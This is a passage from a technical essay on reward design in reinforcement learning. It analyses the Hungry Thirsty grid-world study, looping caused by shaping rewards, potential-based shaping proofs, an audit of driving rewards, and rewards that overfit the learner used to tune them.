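(10 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.05) / 11 = 0.45

Now suppose the agent commutes to food that is d steps away. It eats until it becomes thirsty and then walks back to drink. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back at once, since it could not eat on arrival. The chance that it is still not thirsty after d steps is q = 0.9ᵈ, which is 0.73 for three steps and 0.39 for nine. A round trip takes an average of ten steps until thirst arrives, 10(1 − q) steps to walk back and one to drink, or 21 − 10q altogether. On average, the agent spends

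- 11(1 − q) steps hungry and thirsty,
- 10 − 9q steps hungry only,
- q steps thirsty only,
- 9q steps neither hungry nor thirsty.

Multiplying these by P23's four numbers and dividing by the length of the round trip gives

average reward = (4.45 + 5.55q) / (21 − 10q)

The table shows the share of time that the agent spends in each state and the average reward that results.

| State | P23's number | Staying at the water | Commuting, food 3 steps away | Commuting, food 9 steps away |
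|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| Hungry only | 0.5 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Thirsty only | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 20% |
| Average reward per step | | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Commuting is better when the food is up to six steps away, and staying at the water is better when it is seven or more. By the metric, however, commuting is better at any distance. With food nine steps away, a commuting agent is free of hunger about 23 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that stays at the water never is.

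The calculation leaves out discounting and the 200-step limit. It also assumes that the agent starts at the water and that a drink always works at once, without thirst returning on the same step. Booth and colleagues used discounting and full runs in their test, and their results match the calculation for both placements.

The flaw is in the second number, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent can stay in that state indefinitely by standing at the water, whereas it has to keep walking to reach the state worth 1.0. If P23's other numbers stay the same, commuting is better than staying at the water at a distance of nine steps only if the second number is less than about 0.38. This limit falls as the distance grows, from about 0.76 at three steps to about 0.15 at 16 steps, the longest distance on the larger grid. That may be why only a third of the rewards written for the larger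 grid were valid at the longest distance, compared with 56 per cent on the smaller one. With groups of 12 and 18 people, though, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The third number hardly matters, because an agent that becomes thirsty cannot eat again and is hungry one step later. For the same reason, Singh, Lewis and Barto's best reward could give twice as much for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty without making the agent seek thirst. A writer who considered the four states separately could not tell that one of the numbers is nearly irrelevant and another decisive.

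In the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives 0.5 for that state. Finding out whether 0.5 is too much requires a calculation for the longest walk or an agent trained on the reward function.

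### Judging a reward from its numbers

Another experiment with the same task suggests that people also find it hard to judge rewards written by someone else. The 11 practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, all of whom had done reinforcement learning research, read the rules of Hungry Thirsty, took a quiz and played the game. They also saw 12 runs that a supposed domain expert had ranked from best to worst. They then compared rewards in pairs, most of them taken or adapted from Booth and colleagues' participants. When they had only the rewards and the ranked runs to guide them, they picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

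Individual results varied widely around the average. Three people chose correctly every time, while 55 per cent of the group did no better than chance. Six people spent longer on this part than on the parts where they had extra help, and still did worse. One participant complained that it was very hard to tell from a reward function what an agent would do.

The researchers looked for rewards that differed in scale or ranked the states myopically, so the pairs were not a random sample. They counted a reward as better if agents trained on it scored higher on average across three learning algorithms and many settings. A participant could therefore work out the optimal policy correctly and still lose a point by misjudging how quickly agents would learn.

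### How people without training give rewards

The participants in both studies knew that an agent maximises a sum. Many lay people presumably do not know this, but earlier experiments found that they give rewards in a similar way. Those experiments mostly concern live feedback, in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, first looked at data from 46 earlier trainers, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 of whom had taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game. The remaining trainer gave equal amounts.

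Generous rewards are a problem if the agent adds them up. If walking in a circle earns the agent more reward than punishment, it may do best by never finishing the task, like the arm that touches the cube forever. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

To see how much damage this does, they modelled the rewards that the 19 trainers gave the hill-climbing car, and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, as did 18 of them with a factor of 0.99. Agents that considered only the immediate reward, or looked only slightly further ahead, did much better. This suggests that the trainers' rewards were good judgements of individual actions but worked poorly when added up over time.

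Knox and Stone acknowledge that the original trainers had taught an agent that looked only at immediate reward, and may have adapted to it. They therefore ran a new experiment in which 42 people recruited online each taught a simulated robot to find its way across a grid, with the robot's discount factor fixed throughout. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Most trainers rewarded more than they punished overall, but at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most did the opposite. People can evidently adapt when they see that their rewards are not working, though many did not adapt enough.

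Knox and Stone also found a partial remedy, which was to send the robot back to the start when it reached the goal instead of ending the run. Agents with discount factors below 1 then generally did well, because reaching the goal no longer stopped their rewards. This would not have helped P23, because no goal ends a run of Hungry Thirsty early. The agent settles into the cycle that brings the most reward per step, which may be the wrong one.

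Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) suggest in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people give such feedback because they use a reward to signal "that was right" and expect the learner to work out what they want. A learner that interprets rewards this way has no reason to walk in circles, because it gains nothing by repeating a step it already knows is right.

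To test the idea, the researchers asked people recruited online to teach virtual dogs on a nine-tile grid to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. For 36 of the 39 participants whose data the researchers used, a dog that wanted only to maximise its rewards could gain by going round in a circle. One such loop led up the path, through the garden and back to the start. On average, the praise and treats along this loop outweighed the punishment for entering the garden.

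The researchers had invented the numbers on the scale, and real dogs might mind a scolding far more than they enjoy praise. So Ho and colleagues asked each participant whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all, and used these answers to judge the loops through the garden. They also repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half had a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, such as treats and shocks, and half had one with only praise and scolding. The results were almost the same, with exploitable loops for 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other.

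The participants mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one. Another sixteen rewarded the dog for stepping onto any tile of the path, even when it was walking away from the house. The second strategy closely resembles what Booth and colleagues' participants did, since it rewards the dog for being in a good place regardless of where it goes next.

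Booth and colleagues point out the similarity to Knox and Stone's findings. But the explanation in terms of communication applies less easily to researchers and students than to dog trainers. A dog trainer may sincerely believe that the dog will understand what is meant, while someone who has taken a course on reinforcement learning knows that the algorithm will not. It seems more likely that these participants knew the definition of return but did not apply it, perhaps because adding up rewards by hand requires estimating how long the agent will spend in each state. By contrast, ranking four states takes a minute, and participants could always train an agent and see what happened.

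### One small grid and many students

Because the sample is small, with 16 failures among 30 people, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 70 per cent. The figure also pools two groups that worked on grids of different sizes, because the researchers changed the task after the first 12 sessions. Keeping the larger grid would probably have produced more failures, and using only short distances would have produced far fewer, since 83 per cent of the rewards were valid at those distances.

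The participants may also not represent people who write rewards for a living very well. Shi and Knox cite the study as evidence that even experienced practitioners struggle, but 29 of the 30 participants were students, and an undergraduate could qualify through a single course. But PhD students write many published rewards, so the sample may be fairly similar to the people who write rewards for research papers. We can infer much less from it about engineers who have worked on one robot for years.

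An hour is a short time for a design task. In the researchers' experiments, training one agent with a deep learning algorithm took between 3 and 11 minutes, so participants who chose such an algorithm could test only a few ideas. Practitioners usually have weeks, and colleagues who can check their work, but their agents may take days to train and their rewards usually have more than four terms.

The most serious limit is probably that the study used a single toy task, Hungry Thirsty. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty does unusual harm in this task, because the agent can collect that reward without effort far from the food. Similar rewards may do less harm in other tasks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) provides a little evidence from a second task, in which people tuned rewards for landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten of 11 participants chose dense rewards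 over sparse ones, so the preference for dense rewards is not peculiar to Hungry Thirsty. That study did not test whether people add the rewards up.

The driving audit is better evidence that the error occurs outside the laboratory. In the roundabout reward, the speed bonus and the collision penalty each look sensible separately, and the problem appears only when they are added together. Its designers had far more than an hour, but unlike the participants in the grid-world study, they had no simple metric they could copy to get a valid reward.

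## Adding rewards for intermediate steps

Twenty-nine of the 30 participants in the grid-world study added hints to a reward that didn't need them, a practice called shaping. The agent trains on the sum of the true reward, which measures the outcome, and a shaping reward, which is meant to speed up learning. The textbook advice is to avoid shaping because a hint can change which policy is optimal. Theorists have known since 1999 how to add hints without this risk, but reward writers seem to use the method rarely.

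### A rider rewarded for progress

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle on a road that has four places in a row and the goal just beyond the fourth. The rider loses 1 point for each step along the row and gains 100 for the step into the goal, with no discounting. To help the rider find the way, the designer adds 3 points for each step forward along the row but subtracts nothing extra for a step back. A step forward now gains 2 points, and a step back still loses 1.

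Riding straight from the first place to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. A rider who first goes one step forward and one step back gets 107, and every further detour adds another point. Without discounting, the optimal policy is therefore never to arrive. With a discount factor below about 0.995, arriving is better because the 100 points outweigh the small gains from going back and forth. Whether the hint does harm therefore depends on the discount factor.

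Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give a well-known early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished for the rest. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where a robot rewarded for reaching the ball may collect so much reward by touching it that scoring hardly matters.

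Penalizing wrong moves instead of rewarding right ones stops an agent from gaining reward by going in circles, but it still relies on the designer knowing the route. Knox discusses a grid in which a step towards the goal gives 0 and any other step gives −1. If the goal moves, or the designer was wrong about which steps lead to it, the agent loses points for going the right way. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal avoids this problem because it measures the time taken and leaves the choice of route to the agent.

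### Hints that cancel out

The remedy is to take back on the way out whatever the agent received on the way in. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can do this with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The agent then trains on

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. A step to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back down costs about as much.

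The proof that this leaves the optimal policy alone needs only addition. Over a run of three steps, the hints contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a run of any length N:

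G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Here G is the return without hints and G′ is the return with them. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀) because s₀ comes before its first action. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, the middle term disappears. The hints then lower every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies does not change.

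On Klassen's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places still give the rider 3 extra points for a step forward, but now take away 3 for a step back. A rider who steps forward and then back loses 2 points overall, the same as without hints.

The same method fixes the robot arm's reward, under which touching the cube forever earned the highest return. Suppose states where the gripper touches the cube have a potential of 10 and all other states have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the arm gains 9.9 when it first touches the cube and loses 0.1 for each further step of contact. In an endless run, the discounted losses add up to 9.9, so touching forever has a return of 0. Completing the hold after twenty steps of touching has a return of 8.2, which is the discounted value of the hold alone.

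The individual rewards look odd, though. On the step that completes the hold, the arm receives 10 for succeeding and loses 10 in potential, for a total of 0. Someone who scores states by how good they look, as most participants in the grid-world study did, would probably think the 0 was a bug.

### When the guarantee holds

Grześ shows that hints can make an agent prefer the wrong end state. In one example, an agent can step from the same state to either of two end states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. The designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With the hints, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. To prevent this, the potential of the end state has to be zero. Dropping the hint on the last step does not help, because the potential of the state before the end state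 then does not cancel. The end state's potential also has to be zero when a time limit cuts a run short, so the same state can need a potential of zero if a run ends there and its usual potential if the run continues.

The discount factor in the hint also has to match the learner's. If the designer of the cube reward left out γ and added Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the arm would no longer lose reward by staying at the cube. With a potential of 20 for touching, the arm would get a return of 20 for touching forever and only 11.8 for completing the hold. Without discounting, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state after which there are no more rewards.

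Even when these conditions hold, the theorem concerns which policies are best, but a learner may never find them. Knox notes that people often overlook the assumptions that the task properly ends and that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state. Most current systems use neural networks, which estimate many states at once.

How much the hints speed up learning depends on the choice of potential. The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected return an agent can get from it, because the hints then contain everything the agent has to learn. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the designer would have to solve the task first to know this value. Rough estimates are easier to find. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential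 is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. In another experiment, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task.

Potential-based hints are close to what the textbooks recommend. Sutton and Barto would put the knowledge behind such hints into the learner's initial estimates of return, and Knox lists a result by Wiewiora that, for some learners, the hints are equivalent to changing those estimates. This helps explain why Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of a potential depends on the learner's initial estimates. They show that adding a constant to the potential can make the hints more effective without changing the preferences they express.

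Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. Other hints can still be safe in a particular task, as the bicycle hint is with a discount factor of 0.99. But a designer who uses one needs an argument about that task, because the general theorem no longer applies.

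### What writers do instead

Knox and colleagues looked for such arguments in the driving audit and found none. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and four did not. The other two were arguable. One penalised distance from the middle of the lane, but only for a low-level controller that had to stay in a lane another part of the system had chosen. The other rewarded keeping to the right, which the law requires in some American states.

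The clear cases include rewards for overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes, not steering straight, and having the turn signal on. Each hint is sensible on most stretches of road, but the penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

The auditors closely examined ten papers, including eight of these 13. None of the eight described its hints separately from its true reward or discussed whether the hints could change the optimal policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, by Jaritz and colleagues, discussed a harmful effect. They rewarded their racing car with its speed multiplied by (cos α − d), where α is the angle between the car and the road and d is the car's distance from the middle of the road. The car stayed near the middle instead of cutting corners as a racing driver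 would, and they acknowledged that it therefore did not drive the best line.

Researchers may have considered the question without discussing it in their paper, but readers of the other papers cannot separate the effects of rewards for intermediate steps from those of poor learning. Only three of the eight papers reported the return their agents achieved. When a trained car collides often, the return helps show whether the agent failed to maximise its reward or maximised a reward that permits collisions.

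The grid-world study is a cleaner test of this habit because its participants did not need to add intermediate rewards. Such rewards can speed up learning in this task, so adding them was not pointless. But Booth and colleagues later trained agents on 107 of the participants' rewards using four algorithms. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the reward that only copied the metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], did best.

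In a larger test with a simpler algorithm and a discount factor of 0.99, the best of 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which gives no credit for quenching thirst. This reward equals the metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every run lasts 200 steps, the change does not affect which policy eats most often.

The study's format probably made shaping look more dangerous than it has to be. Participants assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst, so they could not write a potential-based hint, which depends on two successive states. Such a hint could give a point when the agent stopped being thirsty and take it back when thirst returned. P23 could encourage drinking only by rewarding every step on which the agent was not thirsty, which is how the agent came to settle at the water. The format cannot explain the shaping in the driving papers, which could use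 any formula.

### The case for hints without guarantees

Writers who add shaping rewards freely can reasonably argue that an agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. Jaeger and colleagues recount that early driving research rewarded forward speed and ended the run at any infraction. This worked only where there were no other road users. In traffic, these rewards gave agents too little to learn from, so designers began adding terms for position, heading and comfort. A potential function for traffic would have to estimate how promising every situation is, which is a large part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

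Potential-based shaping, the safe method, may also bring little extra speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that the robot learns only marginally faster. Most earlier tests used small grids and other simple systems, while robotics has relied mainly on ordinary shaping. The benchmark also finds that learning is much less sensitive to the size of potential-based terms than to the size of ordinary ones. The derivation suggests why, since a potential ten times as large cancels just as completely. Designers who use potential-based terms should therefore have fewer numbers to tune.

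Knox and colleagues recommend that designers who use hints write the true reward first, define the hints as a separate function, and report the return under both. On Klassen's road, a rider who goes back and forth for 100 steps has a return of 50 with the hints and −100 without them. If the designer plotted both returns over training, the curves would move apart, showing that the agent was learning well but the hints were wrong. A plot of only the return with hints would show steady improvement. Keeping the functions separate also lets the designer gradually reduce the hints to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the true reward alone.

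Following the advice takes only a few lines of code, but it assumes that the writer can state the true reward. Knox and colleagues admit that the boundary between the true reward and hints is unclear in driving, where nobody has stated the true objective. Their two arguable papers are examples of this. A writer can at least label a term as a hint if nobody would miss it when the car drove well without it.

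### Simple and shaped rewards compared

*CaRL*, the driving study by Jaeger and colleagues, directly tests whether hints are worth having. The shaped reward, taken from Roach, compares the car's speed, position and heading with values that hand-written rules consider ideal. The simple reward, which the researchers designed, gives points for completing the route and multiplies each step's points by a factor below 1 for minor faults such as speeding. The researchers trained agents on both rewards with PPO and varied the batch size, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over for each update. The table gives the mean driving score over five training runs and the standard deviation between runs.

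| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with hints | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The added rewards helped when batches were small. With large batches, the agent trained on them hardly drove on many routes, because a stationary car still scores well for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise get an agent out of this habit. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so longer training might have improved its score.

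When each reward is used with its better batch size, the simple reward wins by only 4 points, which is less than the variation between runs of the shaped reward. The simple reward's larger advantage is that it keeps working as training grows. With 300 million recorded steps and batches of 16,384, it reached a score of 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but the simple reward also had better settings and thirty times as much data. These results all come from simulation with one learning algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues expect that algorithms based on Q-learning, another common type, might learn less easily from their simple reward.

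The result is limited evidence for rewarding only success, because the simple reward gives credit on nearly every step. Like a well-made hint, it gives nothing for driving in circles, since the agent can collect each stretch of the route only once, for a total of 100 points. Progress along the route is also part of the benchmark's own metric. In the nuPlan simulator, a run continues for 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route, so the researchers added a small bonus to the simple reward for every moment without a serious infraction. The comparison therefore favours dense rewards tied closely to the metric over dense rewards that prescribe how to drive, but it does not test a reward given only on arrival.

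Robot designers still combine reward terms by hand and learn what behavior the combination rewards by watching the trained robot. NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for its robot simulator, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. It multiplies forward speed by a measure of how well the robot's heading matches the command, so a robot gets no reward for driving fast at right angles to it. The robots learned faster, but when the command pointed behind them they drove in reverse, because both terms were negative and their product was positive. Jaeger and colleagues also multiply terms, but their penalty factors all lie between 0 and 1, so two faults cannot combine into a reward. Plotting the tutorial's speed and heading terms separately would have exposed the problem, since both would have been negative while the total reward rose.

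## Tuning by trial and error

Few reward writers keep their first choice of numbers and hints. Knox divides the process of revising them into four steps:

1. Write a candidate reward and the rest of the problem, such as the conditions that end a run.
2. Choose a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy isn't right, change the problem, especially the reward, and train again.

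Because the reward keeps changing, the writer needs another measure to decide whether the policy is right. Knox and colleagues note that this can be an explicit metric or the writer's own judgement. Researchers sometimes jokingly call this trial-and-error process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeats the joke. Language models can now carry out the same process.

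### How common the loop is

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. Twenty-two (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Half of the 24 had last written a reward for a robotics task. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching agents after training, and 15 by plotting a performance metric. Fifteen said they had started from a reward that somebody else had written. A reused reward may include adjustments that the earlier team made for its own learner.

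In the driving audit, all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also tuned by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms until the learner produced a policy they liked. The process behind the other 11 papers is unknown.

In the grid-world study, 28 of the 30 participants tried at least two rewards, and the average was 4.1. About half of them identified a specific error before at least one of their changes. Participant P5, for example, decided that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would keep incurring it until it got back to the water. Others changed a number to see what happened. Booth and colleagues observed that participants typically kept editing after they had written a reward that encoded the task.

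### What makes a reward overfit

A writer who tests every draft on one learner may end up with a reward that suits only that learner. (A learner here means an algorithm together with its settings, such as the learning rate.) Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfit, a term from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and do badly on new ones. They define it by comparing two rewards, r₁ and r₂:

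E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

M is the score on the task metric, D₁ is the learner or learners used for tuning, and D is all the learners people might use the reward with. (The original definition also lets the environment vary.) The reward r₁ is overfit if some alternative r₂ has a lower M on D₁ but a higher average M across D. Suppose r₁ scores 50 with the learner its writer used and 10 with each of two others, while r₂ scores 40 with all three. The writer will choose r₁, although it averages about 23 and r₂ averages 40.

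The verdict depends on what D includes. An engineer who will only use one learner has little reason to care how the reward works with others, but a researcher who publishes a reward in a benchmark has more, because other people will use it to compare algorithms. Knox and colleagues point out that such a comparison tends to favour the algorithm used to tune the reward. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helped. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it even if the component has no general value.

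Knox and colleagues suspect that practitioners usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, so the reward they chose may not suit the longer training.

### Thousands of rewards on one task

Booth and colleagues tested how much the choice of learner matters in Hungry Thirsty, the grid-world task in which the agent has to drink before it can eat. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state and corrects the estimate slightly after each step. They varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which sets the size of the correction, and trained ten agents on each reward function with each setting.

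A second experiment compared four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a version of Q-learning that makes its estimates with a neural network. Training neural networks takes longer, so this experiment used only 107 rewards. Study participants had written all of them, and all were valid when food and water were close together.

The researchers ranked the rewards by the metric's total over all of training, so a reward that produced fast learning scored well. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

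| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

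Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two learners rank two rewards in the same order about 56 per cent of the time, and 0.25 means about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

One participant's reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], shows how large the difference can be. The four numbers are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. Agents trained on it with DDQN were free of hunger for an average of 46 steps in a 200-step run, while agents trained with A2C hardly ever ate. Because the researchers had picked this reward for its extreme gap, they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The averages were then about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C, a gap that is still large but only a little over half its original size.

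### Changing the discount factor can change the task

The correlations for the discount factor mix two effects, since changing γ can affect both how well an algorithm learns and which policy is optimal. Knox distinguishes a discount factor that is part of the problem, and determines which policies are best, from one that is only a setting of the algorithm. The metric in Hungry Thirsty does not discount, so γ is only a setting in these experiments. But changing it can still change the optimal policy, as it did for the robot arm and the cube, and then even a perfect learner would behave differently.

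Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] with each setting of the discount factor γ. The agents were free of hunger for about 50 steps per run with γ = 0.99 and 5 with γ = 0.5. This reward makes hunger alone slightly worse than hunger with thirst, so drinking slightly lowers the agent's reward until it reaches the food. With γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for about 3 per cent of its value, and a rough calculation suggests that drinking is worthwhile only if the food is at most three steps from the water. On the larger grid, the food is always at least five steps away. The optimal policy is therefore to stay thirsty, so the low score doesn't measure how well the agent learned.

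The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], by contrast, is positive only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, so the optimal policy is to keep returning to the food, whatever the discount factor. Yet agents managed only 6 steps per run with γ = 0.99, compared with 47 with γ = 0.8. They failed to learn the optimal policy with γ = 0.99, probably because a loss of 1 on every step adds up to −100, compared with −5 with γ = 0.8, so their estimates had to move much further from starting values near zero.

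Comparing learning rates avoids this ambiguity, because the learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal. The correlation in that comparison is only 0.11, so the main finding does not depend on the discount factor.

### Poor rewards and lucky ones

The large pool contains many rewards that nobody would write. Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed rewards that score hunger alone at least as high as both states without hunger. This rule still allows 756 combinations that score being hungry and thirsty highest, so the optimal policy is never to drink. The rule as printed would leave 3,996 rewards instead of 5,196, so the actual pool may differ somewhat. If two rewards both teach an agent to starve, chance largely decides which ranks higher. Many such pairs would pull the correlation towards zero even if the good rewards kept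 their ranks.

Writers care more about whether the best rewards stay good. To test this, Booth and colleagues took the top rewards for each setting and trained 1,000 new agents on each. The table gives the average number of steps per run without hunger, calculated from the intervals they report. A dash marks a combination they did not retest.

| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
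| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], first at 0.99 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5], first at 0.8 | 41 | 44 | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1], first at 0.5 | 30 | – | 49 |

The winner at 0.99 was at least as good as the other winners on their own settings. It ranked below them at first because the original ranking used only ten agents per reward, and among thousands of candidates the top one is likely to have been lucky. The retests still support the researchers' general claim, since the best reward for one setting beat a top-three reward from another in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involve the winner at 0.99, but even that reward reached only 27 steps with the higher learning rate, compared with 38 for that setting's winner.

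Luck also makes the correlations hard to interpret. If the researchers had ranked the rewards twice with the same learner, using ten new agents each time, the two rankings would not have matched perfectly either. They do not report such a comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement between learners is noise.

The comparison of algorithms uses a better but much smaller pool of rewards. With 107 rewards, a correlation within about 0.13 of zero could easily arise by chance, and only the correlation between PPO and A2C is clearly different from zero. Strong agreement between the other pairs of algorithms is still unlikely. Each algorithm also ran with only one group of settings. PPO's learning rate, for example, was five times DDQN's, so a difference between those two may come from the settings.

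Evidence from other tasks is more limited. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) describes complex dependencies between a learner's settings and the reward in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and recommends searching for both together. This supports the idea that the best reward depends on the learner, but does not show how often tuning by hand goes wrong.

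### What people discarded

To see whether people overfit their rewards, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if one of the participant's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at short distances, 15 (68 per cent) met this criterion. With a sample of 22, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 84 per cent.

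The 20,000-point threshold is lower than it sounds. A point is one step without hunger, and the researchers summed points over 5,000 training runs of 200 steps each, so the threshold is a difference of four steps per run. Participants discarded an average of about three reward functions, each tested with three algorithms, so a typical participant had about nine chances to cross the threshold, including by luck.

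Booth and colleagues also report a stricter measure that averages each reward's score over all three algorithms before comparing the rewards. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had discarded a clearly better reward. The 24 probably include the two people who tried only one reward and so had nothing to discard, and without them the share would be 50 per cent.

Neither measure tests the whole definition of overfitting. An overfit reward must do better than the alternative with the learner its writer used, but the researchers did not check this because they set aside the participants' own learners. Some of the 15 may have chosen a reward that was worse with every learner, perhaps after seeing one unlucky agent. Others may have chosen well for the learner they submitted, which is what they were told to do and what the bonus rewarded.

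P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The final reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] multiplied by 100, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy. By the same rough calculation as for P23's reward, both of P20's rewards make commuting the better policy even with food nine steps away. The score therefore probably fell more because of the size of the numbers than because of the behavior they reward. Standard settings may work poorly with rewards of 100, while P20's own settings may have worked well.

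### The case for fitting the reward to the learner

There is a reasonable argument for choosing a reward to suit the learner, even though the word "overfit" suggests a mistake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward as the one whose trained agent scores highest on the metric, so the best reward may differ from one agent to another.

A search for the best reward in Hungry Thirsty tested 3,240 candidates, giving each agent a single life of 75,000 steps. It used the best learning rate and amount of exploration found for each reward, so that no reward would lose merely because a fixed setting did not suit it. The best reward, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], clearly beat every reward that depended only on hunger. It gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when the agent is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst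 in this way, but too large a penalty kept the agent from eating often enough.

In another task, the agent has to open boxes to get food, but food is available only in the second half of its life. If the reward counts only food, the agent learns nothing from it during the first half. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found also gives credit for opening boxes, so the agent already knows how to open them when food becomes available.

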